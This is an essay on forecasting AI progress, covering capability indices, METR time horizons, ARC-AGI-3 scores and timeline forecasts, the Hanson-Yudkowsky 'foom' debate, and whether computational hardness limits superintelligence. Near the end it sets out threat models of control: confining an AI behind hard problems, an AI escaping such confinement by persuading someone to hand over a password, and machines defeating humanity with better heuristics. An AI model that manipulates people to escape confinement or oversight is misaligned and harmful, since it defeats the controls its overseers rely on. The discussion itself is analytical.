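Here s sets how sharply scores on a given test rise with capability. The formula has the same form as the one for chess ratings, with a test in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. For example, on a test with D = 2 and s = 3, GPT-4o (capability 1.77) should score about 33%, and GPT-5 (capability 2.65) about 88%.

Different models have taken overlapping sets of tests, so a computer can estimate the models' capabilities and the tests' difficulties together. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They found that the leading models had improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Extending that trend put the leading models at about 4.4 units by October 2028.

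Ho and colleagues tested the method on past data. Extending the trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year, because reasoning models such as o1 were about to appear. The capability scale is also hard to interpret. They admit that nobody knows exactly what a score of 3 means, and a single score can't show differences between models, such as a strength in programming or a weakness with images.

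The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a rescaled version of the index up to date. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra led with 166 in September 2026. A high score doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

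### Tasks measured in human time

METR records how long people take to do a set of tasks, then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes about half the tasks that take a person an hour, a larger share of shorter tasks, and a smaller share of longer ones.

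METR at first reported that the horizon doubled about every seven months, with signs of faster growth from 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest horizon as about one working week, doubling every 3.6 months. A working year of 2,000 hours is fifty times as long as a 40-hour week, so reaching it would take 5.6 doublings. Models would get there in the summer of 2028 at 3.6 months per doubling, or in early 2030 at the old rate of seven months.

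These dates depend on the tasks used to measure the trend. By January 2026 the best models could already do nearly all of METR's tasks, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges, so METR had to add longer and more open-ended ones. The models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, which helps explain why models have improved so fast at programming and mathematics. The trend in those fields may not extend to choosing a good research question.

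It is also unclear how long a horizon a machine would need to replace a programmer. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, because a new model had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that change brings the predicted date forward by only about six months. But in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) later conceded that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough, in which case the trend gives no date.

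### Why a trend bends

Several of these series became steeper in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew 90% faster from April, and that METR's horizon grew 40% faster from October. The agreement suggests that progress accelerated, but the two measures reward many of the same skills. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration in one of the four measures it examined, which came from a programming test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers had not concentrated on that setting.

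In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separates the index by company. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024. Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025, and many people attributed that speedup to AI helping with the research. nostalgebraist suggests it could instead have come from the large-scale use of reinforcement learning for reasoning, which OpenAI had adopted a year earlier.

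The two explanations fit much the same curve but lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic adopted a better training method, its models should keep improving at the new rate. If AI is speeding up the research that improves AI, the rate may keep rising. To choose between these forecasts, a forecaster has to find out what the company changed, which means learning something about how its models are designed. Forecasters can extrapolate without that knowledge only while the trend stays the same.

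### From under 1% to 70% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 is a recent test of how well trends predict ability. Players enter small game-like worlds without instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every world and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but that score isn't directly comparable with the March scores.

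In March the scores on this test were all too close to zero to help a forecaster, and a straight line through them would have stayed near zero for years. Under the stitching formula, a model can improve steadily for a long time before its score moves much. If s(C − D) rises from −7 to −5, the score goes from 0.1% to only 0.7%, while an equal rise from −1 to 1 takes it from 27% to 73%.

Earlier versions of the test were a better guide. On the first, scores rose from zero to about 5% between 2020 and 2024, and then OpenAI's o3 reached about 76% at the end of 2024. On the second, o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8%. A forecaster in March could reasonably have expected from the first version alone that ARC-AGI-3 scores would stay low for a while and then rise abruptly, but could not have told from the record that the rise would come within eight months. The score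 of 70.3% also doesn't show what else the model can do, since people knew how hard the games were for humans but not which other abilities a machine would need to win them.

### 2027 or 2050

Forecasters who know these trends well still disagree by decades about when AI will overtake people. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, now gives some of the earliest dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

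For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May 2026 when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predictions, said 2047.

Part of the gap comes from the difference in milestones. Replacing AI researchers is a narrower achievement than outperforming professionals in every desk job, and a single occupation where AI lags could delay the panel's date by years. But the AI Futures Project's other milestone, beating top experts at virtually everything, is at least as demanding in most fields, and the project thinks it could well come before 2028. The difference in milestones therefore can't explain most of the gap.

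The forecasts also rest on different assumptions. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, whereas the panel's dates have to allow for laws, pauses and shortages of money. The panel answered about six months earlier, before much of the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast. They probably disagree most about whether recent growth will continue or accelerate, and whether success at checkable tasks will extend to other tasks.

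The predicted date depends on the growth rate. In August, Lifland and colleagues supposed that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that a twentyfold speed would mean AI could replace them. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, the date is November 2027. Forecasts for this milestone ranged widely even within the project. Lifland's median was January 2030, and he gave a one in ten chance that it would come after October 2070.

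The main reason for the November revision was a single METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI accounted for most of the increase. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. That is a good reason to revise the model, but also to doubt the new dates, which come partly from the same model with its settings filtered to match METR's estimate. Outsiders also cannot check the estimate closely, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

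### Ability and its effects

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and accept that its abilities will probably keep growing fast. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argue that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects, because both change more slowly than models do. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work.

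Suppose that in 2027 a model diagnoses illness better than any doctor. Hospitals would still have to test it on their own patients, connect it to their records and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. A forecaster could correctly predict when the model would gain this ability and still be wrong by ten years about when patients would benefit. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with checkable answers and performance on open-ended ones. METR's results on judgment support this view, and much of the work in hospitals, courts and companies is open-ended.

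Their argument gives little support to the panel's date of 2050, because the panel was predicting when an ability would arrive, not when it would be adopted. The argument is also weaker for AI companies. A company that builds a better research assistant can use it the same week, without approval from regulators or customers, so progress inside these companies could be much faster than change elsewhere. To predict the effects outside them, a forecaster would need other data, such as how quickly hospitals and law firms have adopted new tools in the past.

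## Which generalisations carry over to a new kind of mind?

People apply a generalisation beyond the cases that produced it when they extend the growth of effective compute into the 2030s, or when they expect a superintelligence to defeat humanity because stronger players win at chess. In a series of blog posts in late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about when this is justified. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republishes those posts. "Foom" is their word for a sudden leap in ability by a single AI that improves itself.

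Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century. Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that one AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%. He attributed the difference to the abstractions they relied on. Hanson's came mostly from economists who study growth, while Yudkowsky had developed many of his himself.

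Hanson began with the precedent of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who saw in 1962 that computers could help people make better tools, including better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If tools that improve tools could carry a small group far ahead of everyone else, this group should have had a good chance. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and he asked why a small team's AI would be different. Yudkowsky found the comparison of a computer mouse with a self-improving AI "such a flabbergasting notion" that he turned to the more general question of what makes two cases alike.

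### Three posts on method

People who take the outside view assume that a new case will turn out as similar cases did, while those who take the inside view work from the details of the case itself, which often makes them too optimistic. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives the example of Christmas shopping. People predict when they will finish more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by imagining this year's trips to the shops, and the more detail they imagine, the less accurate they are.

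Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for shopping and ordinary software projects. *The Outside View's Domain* (Yudkowsky, 2008), an imaginary dialogue, explains why it becomes less reliable as a new case differs more from past ones. Someone who has watched many people sleep can expect the next person to sleep for about eight hours, but should be less sure about a cat. Another speaker asks whether every software manager will now insist that his project differs from other projects as a cat differs from a human. The reply that such managers are fools is fair, but it doesn't show how to tell a real difference from an excuse.

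*The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky's first post on method in the debate, proposed a way to handle cases without close precedents. Engineers could calculate the path of the first moon rocket because they could predict how each part would behave. Nobody can do that for a superintelligence. Yudkowsky advised working out which causes are operating and drawing only rough conclusions, and only where the evidence strongly favours one side.

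His main example was Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 2008 he had no objection to extending it to 2015, but he objected to extending it past the arrival of superintelligence, because human engineers produced the trend and different engineers should produce a different one. He expected progress to speed up if the new engineers thought a million times faster, but he would not say by how much.

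Hanson relied on a longer trend. By his count, growth had jumped to a faster rate about four times, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From the spacing and size of these jumps, he estimated that another was likely within a century and that the economy would then double in somewhere between a week and a month. Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series failed to continue. Hanson gave that a probability between 1/4 and 1/2, so he was much less confident in his trend than an astronomer is in the orbit of Mercury.

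Hanson's reply, *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, rejected the idea that some features of a thing are deep and others superficial, and argued that an abstraction should suit its purpose. To calculate how hard a hammer hits, we need its length, the mass of its head and how much energy it loses in recoil. To judge it as a wall decoration, we need its texture and colour. A mask of the same texture and colour is therefore similar to the hammer as a decoration but not as a tool. Hanson thought growth economics was a suitable abstraction for the arrival of machine minds, and that in its terms the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were relevantly similar events.

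Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, asked how anyone knows which features matter for a given purpose. Someone who chooses what to pack by volume and mass will have trouble with a thin pin ten feet long, which has little of either. They will add shape to the list because they can picture trying to fit the pin into the box, so their choice of abstraction depends on a picture of what causes what. Similarly, one person may predict that Socrates will die of hemlock because other people have, while a chemist may predict it from what the poison does where nerves meet muscles, without ever having seen it happen. Yudkowsky argued that to group brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under the word "singularity" was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

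One reader thought the hemlock example unfair, because it gave one method to a five-year-old and the other to a graduate. Another comment was that Yudkowsky's favourite term, "optimisation process", is just as broad, and it does cover both natural selection and human thought. Hanson answered that his categories were not an arbitrary list of events, because thousands of researchers had spent decades testing the abstractions of growth economics on systems whose capacity depends mainly on accumulated knowledge. He argued that a self-improving AI would be such a system.

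### What counts as a test

Hanson turned this into a rule that we should test an abstraction on nearby cases, where there is plenty of evidence, before applying it to distant ones. An astronomer who thinks an unknown kind of matter fills the voids between galaxies should first try to find or make some close to home. People can invent theories much faster than they can check them, so, he writes, "Far is just the wrong place to try new things." In *Vet Abstractions*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson says his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that they use untested abstractions. He proposes collecting examples and checking which of an abstraction's claims hold for them.

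Yudkowsky asked how the rule would have worked just before humans appeared. An observer who trusted only ideas confirmed by evidence from earlier animals would hardly have foreseen cities. Hanson conceded that some such observers might not have had enough evidence to make decent predictions. His concession shows that the rule can fail but doesn't supply a better one, because an observer free to use untested ideas could have predicted almost anything.

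Yudkowsky's stronger objection was that several abstractions can pass the same test. Transistor counts may rise with time, with the money invested in factories and research, or with the amount of thinking engineers do. All three increased together for decades, so the record of Moore's Law fits each account. Their predictions differ only when something changes how fast the engineers think.

He found the same weakness in an economic model where inventors combine existing ideas three at a time. With N ideas, the number of possible combinations is

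N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6

Combining ideas three at a time gives 161,700 combinations for 100 ideas and more than 166 million for 1,000. The model uses only one consequence of this formula, that there are more ideas than people to explore them. Any theory with that consequence would fit the history of growth equally well. Even if economists have tested it thoroughly, those tests are no evidence about where ideas come from.

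Yudkowsky also accused Hanson of applying the rule unevenly. In a 1998 paper, Hanson had modelled an economy in which computers do human work and become cheaper over time, but never work faster than people. Yudkowsky asked how many new assumptions someone could add to a standard equation before it became untested. Hanson replied that he had used one of the simplest standard models, which represents labour as a single quantity and doesn't separate the number of workers from their speed. He has also said that testing is a matter of degree and should affect how confident a forecaster is. This makes the rule more reasonable but less decisive, since two people can accept it and still disagree about how much to trust an old model in a new setting.

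Causal accounts need testing too, and Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky held that progress speeds up most when a new process takes over the work of design, as when human thought took over from natural selection. Improvements to an existing process, such as writing and science, matter less, and ordinary inventions matter least. Hanson pointed out that human culture should then have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, yet the three jumps in growth look about equally large. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write and what they wrote did little for farmers. Hanson admitted that he didn't know enough about the earliest humans to comment on them, so this is weak evidence against Yudkowsky.

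### The Lucas critique

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky connected his objection to a famous argument in economics. In earlier data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a pattern known as the Phillips curve, so it seemed that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But the pattern came from years when the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank stopped trying, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the curve shifted. By the 1970s the United States had both high inflation and high unemployment.

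In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical pattern can break when the process behind it changes, and that a policy based on the pattern may itself cause the change. For example, nobody has ever robbed Fort Knox, where the US government keeps gold. A statistician with only that record would find no connection between robberies and the number of guards, and might recommend dismissing the guards. Without guards to deter them, thieves might then try to rob it.

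Lucas concluded that economists should build their models on things that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology. New Classical economists tried to do so, but Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) argues that the critique still applies to their models. Looking for deeper causes therefore doesn't guarantee finding stable ones. Much ordinary forecasting is also unaffected by the critique, because an old pattern can keep giving good predictions as long as the process behind it lasts.

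Yudkowsky applied this to Moore's Law. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had drawn a graph on which the trend continued smoothly past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. When Yudkowsky questioned it, Kurzweil replied that superintelligence would be what kept the trend going. To Yudkowsky this had cause and effect the wrong way round. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and then the researchers themselves begin to run on those computers. The first doubling takes 18 months, but it makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next takes nine:

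18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months

On these assumptions, speed becomes infinite after three years. Yudkowsky doesn't believe that figure, since physics sets limits and researchers also have to wait for machines and experiments. He concludes only that progress should be faster than the old trend, and he leaves open how large the returns on such reinvestment would be. The Lucas critique supports about as strong a conclusion. Someone who understood it in 1965 could have warned that the Phillips curve would shift if policy changed, but could not have used it to work out the inflation rate of 1975.

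Hanson urges caution because people always have reasons why the old rules don't apply this time, as enthusiasts for internet companies did in the 1990s. He imagined a company seeking a million dollars from investors. In nearly all of the many models of demand it has tried, sales grow either very slowly or explosively, so it asks the investors to take explosive growth seriously. They should still remember that very few million-dollar investments have returned billions. Yudkowsky answered that Microsoft and Google did grow explosively. Those examples show that the probability of such growth isn't zero, but an investor would want evidence about this particular company before raising their estimate much.

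The outside view is also hard to apply, because people disagree about which past cases resemble superintelligence. Kurzweil compared it with earlier progress in computing, and Hanson compared it with the arrival of farming and industry. An online critic compared belief in it with past beliefs that a new world was coming, all of which were wrong. Each comparison gives a different forecast. Yudkowsky admits that people also disagree about which causes are at work, and that complicated causal models are hard to fit to limited data. But he thinks people can examine a causal model piece by piece, whereas two people with different comparisons have nothing further to discuss.

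Yudkowsky argued that Hanson's forecasts were too low. Hanson modelled the effect of having more emulations, which are software copies of scanned human brains, in an economy made up of them. He left out minds that are faster, larger or better designed. Hanson replied that every model leaves things out, and that leaving a factor out doesn't mean it is negligible. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that all these omissions pushed the estimate in the same direction. That is a good reason to adjust the forecast upwards, unless the model also leaves out things that would slow growth, such as the time experiments take.

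### Scoring the debate

In 2023 a LessWrong contributor went through the published debate and scored the side predictions that already had evidence for or against them. For each one, the contributor asked which man's view would have made someone who believed it more surprised by what happened next.

| Question | Hanson in the debate | Yudkowsky in the debate | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | Almost certainly not | Yudkowsky |
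| Which comes first, AI or brain emulation? | Emulation, somewhat more likely | AI | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can different AI systems share what they have learned? | Yes, as designs become standard | Only with great difficulty | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one system help others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
| Does progress depend more on computing power or on algorithms? | Computing power, along with knowledge | Algorithms | Hanson |
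| Does AI need the knowledge that humans have built up? | Yes, a great deal | Not much, with the right design | Unclear |
| Does progress come from a few big insights or many small ones? | Many small ones | A few big ones | Unclear |

The scorer concluded that Hanson had done a little better, though other weightings could produce a tie or put Hanson well ahead. The scorer also thought the result supported Hanson's rule about tested abstractions. Economic theory had led Hanson to expect that AI designs would converge and that advances would spread, and both happened. Yudkowsky had played down the importance of computing power, partly because human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and this reasoning had led him to predict badly.

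Several readers disputed the verdicts. The scorer gave Hanson credit because people can sometimes combine what two neural networks have learned by averaging their internal settings. One reader objected that this works only if the networks share a starting point and early training, which rules out most pairs of language models. Another said that developers mostly train new systems without reusing old ones, as Yudkowsky would have expected. On computing power, a third thought that sending modern research papers back to 2008 would have helped more than sending modern chips. A fourth argued that Hanson's admiration for Cyc implied that each skill would need its own hand-built knowledge, so the success of deep learning should have astonished him.

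The scorer and a reader could not even agree on why GPT-4 was better than GPT-3. The scorer cited Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who credited hundreds of small improvements. The reader credited much more computing and at most two new insights. One reviewer remarked that if people still argue about how a prediction turned out after the evidence is in, the prediction may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting.

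### What 2025 and 2026 changed

The evidence on brain emulation now favours Yudkowsky even more strongly. Nobody has emulated a human brain, while AI models now complete programming tasks that take people a week. Hanson made his forecast by his usual method, accepting the apparent pace of AI research and the opinion of most older researchers that success was many decades away, then comparing this with projected trends in emulation technology. Relying on established trends and expert opinion misled him here.

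The evidence on computing power is now less one-sided. If algorithms have driven most of the recent gains, as Kaplan says, that is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. However, Yudkowsky also guessed in 2008 that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer of that year. A training run of 10^25 operations would take a desktop doing 10^11 operations a second about three million years. His guess assumed much better algorithms than anyone has found, so nobody has refuted it, but anyone who had planned around it would have badly underestimated the need for chips.

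The evidence on how much AI needs human knowledge has also shifted towards Yudkowsky's view. In 2017 he pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go without studying any human games. The scorer countered with GPT-4, which learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Since then, much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning, which resembles AlphaGo Zero's training, although the models still start from human text.

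Yudkowsky had also predicted that no system would reach humanlike performance at a job such as biology research unless it could learn many other jobs. He understood Hanson to expect a large population of specialised systems that would match humans only collectively. In 2023 the scorer thought it too early to judge. The leading models of 2026 are generalists, which supports Yudkowsky's prediction. Hanson still looks right about the spread of improvements, especially if nostalgebraist is correct that Anthropic sped up by adopting a training method OpenAI already used.

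Yudkowsky made one prediction that is more specific than most of these, though the scorer did not single it out. He thought it unlikely that programmers with only partial insight would build a system that does many tasks well but cannot redesign itself, then improve it fairly smoothly to average human ability. He wrote in advance that this outcome would "count as a hit against me to some degree". The language models of the early 2020s followed a very similar path.

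### How much the score can show

Hanson won three of the five clear verdicts in 2023. Coin flips would have given him at least three wins half the time. Two of his wins also depend largely on the same fact, that developers settled on similar neural networks. The scorer tried to be fair, but picked the questions after the answers were known.

The main disagreement is even harder to score. If we take Hanson's probability for a sudden leap by one AI as 1% and Yudkowsky's as 10%, a leap is ten times as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Hanson's, but the absence of a leap is only 1.1 times as likely (0.99/0.90) on Hanson's view as on Yudkowsky's. Decades without a leap would therefore be only weak evidence for Hanson's view over Yudkowsky's.

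The Lucas critique also applies to the score itself. Hanson's most successful predictions were about how companies and engineers behave. He expected a new technology to start out in many forms and settle into a few, and competitors to copy what works. People were still doing almost all AI research in 2023, so the process behind these patterns had not changed. Yudkowsky never denied that old patterns hold in such conditions. His views on computing power did poorly, and this is more damaging to him because they came from reasoning about how minds work, the kind of reasoning he uses to predict what happens after AI takes over the research.

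To tell the methods apart, people would need to choose a measurable outcome to which the methods assign clearly different probabilities, and write those probabilities down beforehand. Hanson expects improvements to spread and speed up the whole economy, while Yudkowsky expects them to stay mostly inside the system that makes them. A suitable measure is therefore the top AI company's lead, meaning how long ago it had the ability that its closest rival has now. Faster growth would not work as a measure, because both men expect growth to jump.

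Suppose the company's lead is six months when AI takes over most of its research. A forecaster using Hanson's method might give a 10% chance that the lead will exceed 18 months within three years, and one using Yudkowsky's might give 60%. If the lead grows that much, the evidence favours Yudkowsky's method by 6 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours Hanson's by 90 to 40, or 2.25 to 1. The lead could be hard to measure, though, if a company kept its best models secret.

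Past cases could provide a test sooner. Yudkowsky wondered how often causal reasoning had beaten a trend when the two conflicted, and could hardly think of an example. In a later discussion, someone proposed listing old forecasting questions alongside what each method would have predicted. The Phillips curve would be evidence for causal reasoning. The growth of computing power per dollar would be evidence against using it carelessly, because someone who knew only that new kinds of chip were coming would have wrongly expected the trend to break. They would also have needed to know that the trend depended more on engineers and their customers than on any one kind of chip.

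## Do hard problems have efficient shortcuts?

Yudkowsky guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind of roughly human ability, assuming far better algorithms than anyone has found. Whether such algorithms exist is partly a mathematical question. Many problems have too many possible answers for any computer to examine them all, so a machine does well only if some heuristic leads it to good answers quickly. If there are heuristics far better than the ones people use, a superintelligence could do much more than humans with the same computing power, but otherwise it would get stuck on about the same problems.

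Chess shows how much a heuristic can save. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and a game in which each side moves 40 times has 80 half-moves. The number of possible games is therefore about

35^80 ≈ 10^123

A computer that played through a billion billion chess games a second would need about 10^105 seconds to finish, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Alpha-beta pruning is an exact shortcut that skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move. If one move keeps the game level and another loses a rook to some reply, the program can drop the second move without checking whether other replies are even worse. At best this cuts the number of games to its square root, about 10^62, which is still far too many to play through.

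Chess programs therefore choose moves without proving they are best. They look a limited number of moves ahead, concentrate on the promising ones and estimate who stands better at the end of each line. A program that considered three moves in each position and looked 20 half-moves ahead would examine about 3.5 billion lines, compared with about 10^31 if it considered all 35 moves available in a typical position. Programs that work broadly this way beat every human player. So the number of possibilities in a problem is a poor guide to how hard it is to choose well among them.

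### What brains prove

Human brains are more general evidence that hard problems can have efficient shortcuts. A proof 1,000 symbols long, in an alphabet of 30 symbols, is one of about 10^1,477 possible strings, yet mathematicians find proofs with a brain that runs on about 20 watts. People also learn languages, recognise faces and plan journeys, all of which look just as hopeless to do by trying every possibility. Brains must therefore use efficient heuristics for such tasks, and we can infer this without knowing how the heuristics work.

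The human brain proves only that human-level shortcuts exist. Similarly, birds prove that flight is possible, but watching them could not have shown whether anything could fly faster than sound. Chess and Go provide some evidence that better shortcuts exist, since programs found heuristics far better than the human ones. It would be surprising if evolution had found the best possible heuristics for tasks it never selected for, using a brain that has to fit inside a skull and learn everything in one lifetime.

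Mathematics now provides stronger evidence than board games. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026 that solved 372 major open problems. Human mathematicians had tried these problems and failed, so the AI searched the possible proofs better than they had, at least in these cases. Fortnow added that it solved under 10% of the problems it was given. In 2022 he dreamed of an AI that could fill in the details of his own proofs, and he admits in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years.

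As with the trends in test scores, success at tasks with checkable answers is weaker evidence about medicine or politics.

### Easy to check, hard to find

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size n, offers a way to argue that some shortcuts don't exist. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, so doubling the length quadruples the work. Trying every setting of n on/off switches takes 2^n steps, so adding one switch doubles the work. At n = 100, the multiplication takes about 10,000 steps and trying every setting takes about 10^30.

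P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly, however long it takes to find one. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group in a fraction of a second by looking up its 44,850 pairs. But three billion users form about 10^2,229 possible groups of 300, and nobody knows a general method that is much faster than trying them all.

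This problem is NP-complete, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Tens of thousands of other problems are also NP-complete, including colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match. Nearly all theorists believe that none of these problems has an efficient algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

These statements concern worst-case hardness, so an algorithm counts as efficient only if it solves the problem quickly for every input, including inputs that never arise in practice. The problem is easier on the real Facebook, which allows each user at most 5,000 friends. Each member's friend list must include everyone else in the group, so this limit cuts the number of possible groups to about 10^500. A program can cut it much further by removing from each list anyone who is friends with fewer than 298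 of the others on it.

### Hardness as a limit on any mind

In Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013, argues that computational hardness limits every possible intelligence. He thinks people who worry about superintelligence should question their usual assumption that it could do almost anything with information, not just ask whether it could also control the physical world. Complexity theory covers every program that could run on any computer of a kind we know how to design, including programs nobody has written. Finding the shortest tour of many cities, or the most valuable set of goods that a bag can hold, would be just as intractable for a superintelligence as for us.

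Adams thinks this could even help with safety. Cryptographers protect messages by making an attacker solve a hard problem, and engineers might confine AI in a similar way. If they failed to, Adams expects the hard problems throughout nature would probably confine it anyway. He doesn't claim to have an exact method for applying cryptography to AI safety.

If NP-complete problems have no efficient algorithm, that limit would hold for every AI design, as Carnot's limit holds for every heat engine. But this hardness is unproved, and it would guarantee only that some inputs are difficult. A limit that applies equally to humans and machines also doesn't show how far apart their abilities can be. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem efficiently, because they would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect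 heuristics" that evolution gave us.

Aaronson's remark appears in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that replies to earlier versions of the argument. In one of these, Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer, wrote that some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, so people who work on them will never have to fear for their jobs. Gwern answered that chess and Go are hard in the same sense, yet machines had already mastered them.

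Gwern notes that spies rarely break a cipher by solving the hard problem it is based on. The US National Security Agency has instead intercepted computers in the mail to plant devices in them, tapped private cables and stolen keys. Similarly, an AI confined by a hard problem might persuade someone to give it the password.

### How much hardness leaves open

Gwern mainly replies that the worst cases are often avoidable. The number of possible orders for visiting 85,900 cities has more than 386,000 digits, yet researchers have found the shortest tour for one such set. A planning program translated a problem about satellites into a logical formula with nearly 20 million variables, then solved it in 14.5 seconds. Both problems should be impossible by worst-case standards. They were solvable because real cities and schedules have regularities that programs can exploit.

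But an opponent can deliberately create worst cases. Quicksort, a popular sorting method, is usually faster than its rivals but slows down badly on certain lists, and attackers have an incentive to send those lists to a website. A superintelligence in conflict with people might therefore meet more hard cases than one that plans deliveries.

Approximate answers are also often good enough. By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. On a 10,000-kilometre journey, that would add less than five kilometres. People can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. If a warehouse robot sees badly, for example, its owner can put barcodes on the floor to guide it.

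Growth rates also leave out constant factors, such as the speed of the hardware. One machine can be a million times faster than another even if the work grows at the same rate on both. With a thousand times more computing, a machine can handle a problem about 32 times as large if the work grows as n², but only ten more switches if it grows as 2^n. Extra speed or extra copies would therefore help little with a truly exponential problem but a lot with everything else. An AI that exactly matched human heuristics could still have this advantage, because it could run in millions of copies.

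Gwern's last major point is that small advantages can decide contests. Suppose a delivery company spends $97 for every $100 it earns. If a rival with the same revenue plans its routes slightly better and cuts costs by 2%, it makes $4.94 instead of $3, a profit about 65% higher. Advantages also accumulate over many attempts. A player with a 55% chance of winning each game could easily lose a single game, but will win a series of 1,001 games more than 99.9% of the time. This assumes that the games are independent and that the loser of one can keep playing. In a conflict where a single early defeat is final, a small edge helps much less.

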